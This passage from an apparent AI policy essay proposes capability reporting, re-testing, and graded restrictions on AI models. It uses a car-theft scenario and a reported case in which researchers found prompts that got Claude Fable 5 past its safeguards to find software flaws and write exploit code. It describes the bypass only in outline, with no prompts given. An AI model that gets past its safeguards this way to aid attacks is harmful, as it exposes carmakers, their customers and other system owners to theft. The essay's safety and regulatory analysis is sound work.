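| Share aggregated usage data | A credible finding, or a quarterly request | Developer for the query, regulator for the analysis | 5 business days | FDA's Sentinel |

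With these duties in place, the April software would have triggered a re-test in May. Fifty attempts at a success rate of 1 in 30 have an 82 per cent chance of producing at least one success, so the developer would probably have found the ability before the researcher did. If the developer had missed it, her report would have led to a proper check by day 17. The first notice would have been due by day 20, and carmakers would have had their warning by about day 21. The second carmaker, which had no reason to look for its flaw in the original scenario, would then have had a month to find it before the thefts, though it might still have failed.

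### From tighter safeguards to withdrawal

Once a developer has confirmed an ability, someone has to decide what to do about the model. The closest real case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. It shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5 but has stronger safeguards. The case involved a way around those safeguards rather than a newly discovered ability, but most of the possible responses were tested within three weeks.

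Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found prompts that got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed that the government had relaxed the controls.

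The mildest response is to tighten the safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. In the car scenario, a similar filter could block agents from attacking carmakers' servers. This would hinder the thieves, but also the testers carmakers hire to find flaws in them first.

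Verified access is the next step up. The developer blocks the ability for the public but keeps it available to testers who prove their identity and have a carmaker's permission. In the Fable case, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June, before it lifted the order. Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models* puts their number at more than 100. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, wants public rules for early access to models with advanced cyber abilities, including who is eligible. Without such rules, a small supplier of telematics software could lose access while a large carmaker kept it.

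Suspension temporarily stops all use of the model. It makes sense if attacks have begun and no safeguard works yet, as might be true on day 52. But it also takes the model away from defenders. Financial Express reported that the order of 12 June cut off even the US National Security Agency's access to Mythos. A suspension should therefore expire after a set period, such as 14 days, unless the regulator publishes a reason for extending it.

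Withdrawal is permanent, and the developer would have to find and shut down every version of the model. Withdrawal would also be hard to justify if other models have the same ability. *Coordinated Pausing* addresses this problem by proposing that all the leading developers pause certain work once tests find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That would be more effective than withdrawing one model, but far more costly, and it would depend on rivals' cooperation.

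Before choosing, a regulator should find out whether other models can do the same thing. Anthropic tested this after the Amazon report and says every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company had an obvious interest in that result. If the result is correct, the suspension kept very little capability from attackers.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, writes that a government could restrict a model only if it adds to what attackers can already do, or restrict any model with a sensitive capability, even a widely available one. He sees a serious argument for each approach, since restricting one model among many equals imposes a burden for little benefit, but waiting for proof that an ability is new may mean acting too late. The US has published no standard for which findings lead to which restrictions.

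The two tests can apply at different stages. A dangerous ability could justify a short suspension while evaluators run other models in the same agent software. A lasting restriction should require evidence that the model makes attacks materially easier. Comparing models is fairly simple for a single reproducible attack, though Hoefer may be right to doubt that agencies have the expertise to do it in general.

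Anthropic, working with several partners, has also published a common severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The version Anthropic proposed in June scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could obtain it. The researcher's method would score high on the last measure because the agent software is free. For cars, the scale would also need to record what an attacker could make a car do and how many cars they could reach.

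### If the model is open-weight

All four responses depend on the developer controlling the servers that run the model. If the developer published the model's parameters in January, the thieves can run their own copy in June and remove its safeguards. Suspending or withdrawing the model would not affect them. Stein and colleagues note that cloud companies host many open-weight models, so a regulator could ask those hosts to check users or block attacks. But thieves with suitable hardware could avoid the hosts.

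Once an open-weight model's parameters are public, only warning and repair remain. The developer could still confirm the finding, tell the coordinator and hold back the parameters of its next model, while carmakers repair their servers or switch off remote functions. The capability file and the re-tests would therefore matter more for an open-weight model, even though they cannot lead to a recall. A government might also require some models to pass much harder tests before anyone publishes their parameters, because restrictions cannot work afterwards.

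A finding about a closed model can also give early warning about open ones. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, writes that the best Chinese models, which include the strongest open-weight ones, have historically trailed the leading closed models by about six months to a year. Some recent ones appear competitive on certain tasks, so the gap may be shrinking. Even a full year would be shorter than Volkswagen's ID.4 repairs, which were still unfinished after 18 months.

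### Objections

Rescorla's argument points to the most basic objection, that governments should secure the cars and leave the models alone. He considers it impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing AI, since they can turn to open models. He would rather governments helped protect critical systems, including transport. This is a good argument against relying on suspensions and withdrawals, but a weaker one against reporting, because carmakers can't repair everything at once and need to know which parts a new model threatens. Rescorla also thinks attackers currently have the advantage, because they can find many flaws before defenders patch them. Restricting a closed model for two months could give carmakers time to catch up.

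Reports could also guide attackers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share. The risk grows with the number of recipients. If 50 companies each have an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking a method, the chance of at least one leak is $1-0.99^{50}$, or about 40 per cent. With five recipients it is about 5 per cent. The full method could therefore stay with the coordinator, the developer and one or two laboratories, while other carmakers would learn only which type of component is at risk. Some would reasonably complain that they could not check their servers properly without the full method, so the coordinator could offer to run the test for them.

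False alarms are a more practical worry. O'Brien and colleagues expect that vague definitions would lead companies to report too much, to avoid liability, and they cite the US tip line for child abuse material, which has had trouble with its reports. Requiring one verified success, with complete logs, would exclude most rumours. Testing looks affordable for large developers. At the price Anthropic announced for Mythos Preview, re-testing a model four times a year, with 50 attempts each time, could cost half a million dollars a year. A needless suspension would cost far more, which is a reason to pay for quick and careful checks.

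That sum would be a serious burden for a small company, and the hobbyists who wrote the agent software could not pay it. EU chemicals law requires firms to register a substance only if they make or import more than one tonne of it a year. AI law could similarly require scheduled re-tests only for models with many users or very large training budgets. But a model with few users can still be dangerous if one of them is a thief, so a small developer should still have to pass on a verified finding, and the coordinator could pay to reproduce it. The hobbyists would have no duty except perhaps to answer questions.

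Vulnerability disclosure, which security specialists may say already does this work, did only half of it in the scenario. The first carmaker repaired its servers four days after the researcher wrote to it, but disclosure did not help the second carmaker, because its flaw was different and nobody had found it. Even so, regulators may not need a new institution. CERT/CC has coordinated repairs between companies since 1988, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe FLARE-AI, a tool released in July 2026 that sends reports about AI models into CERT/CC's process. Anthropic has promised to take part in a US government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which an executive order created in June 2026. CERT/CC or the clearinghouse could add findings about models to its work if it had staff who could reproduce them.

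The last objection is that no regulator can list every dangerous ability in advance. Many of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought that existing definitions were too vague. A capability file would avoid the need for a list, because an ability would count as unexpected if it was not in the file, just as a side effect does if it is not on a drug's label. A developer might try to escape the duty by writing that its model "may find flaws in software", so that nothing would count as unexpected. The file should therefore state measured results, such as no successes in 50 attempts on imitation carmaker servers with a given budget and agent software. The researcher's two successes would then count as unexpected, even if nobody had thought to list telematics servers as a danger.
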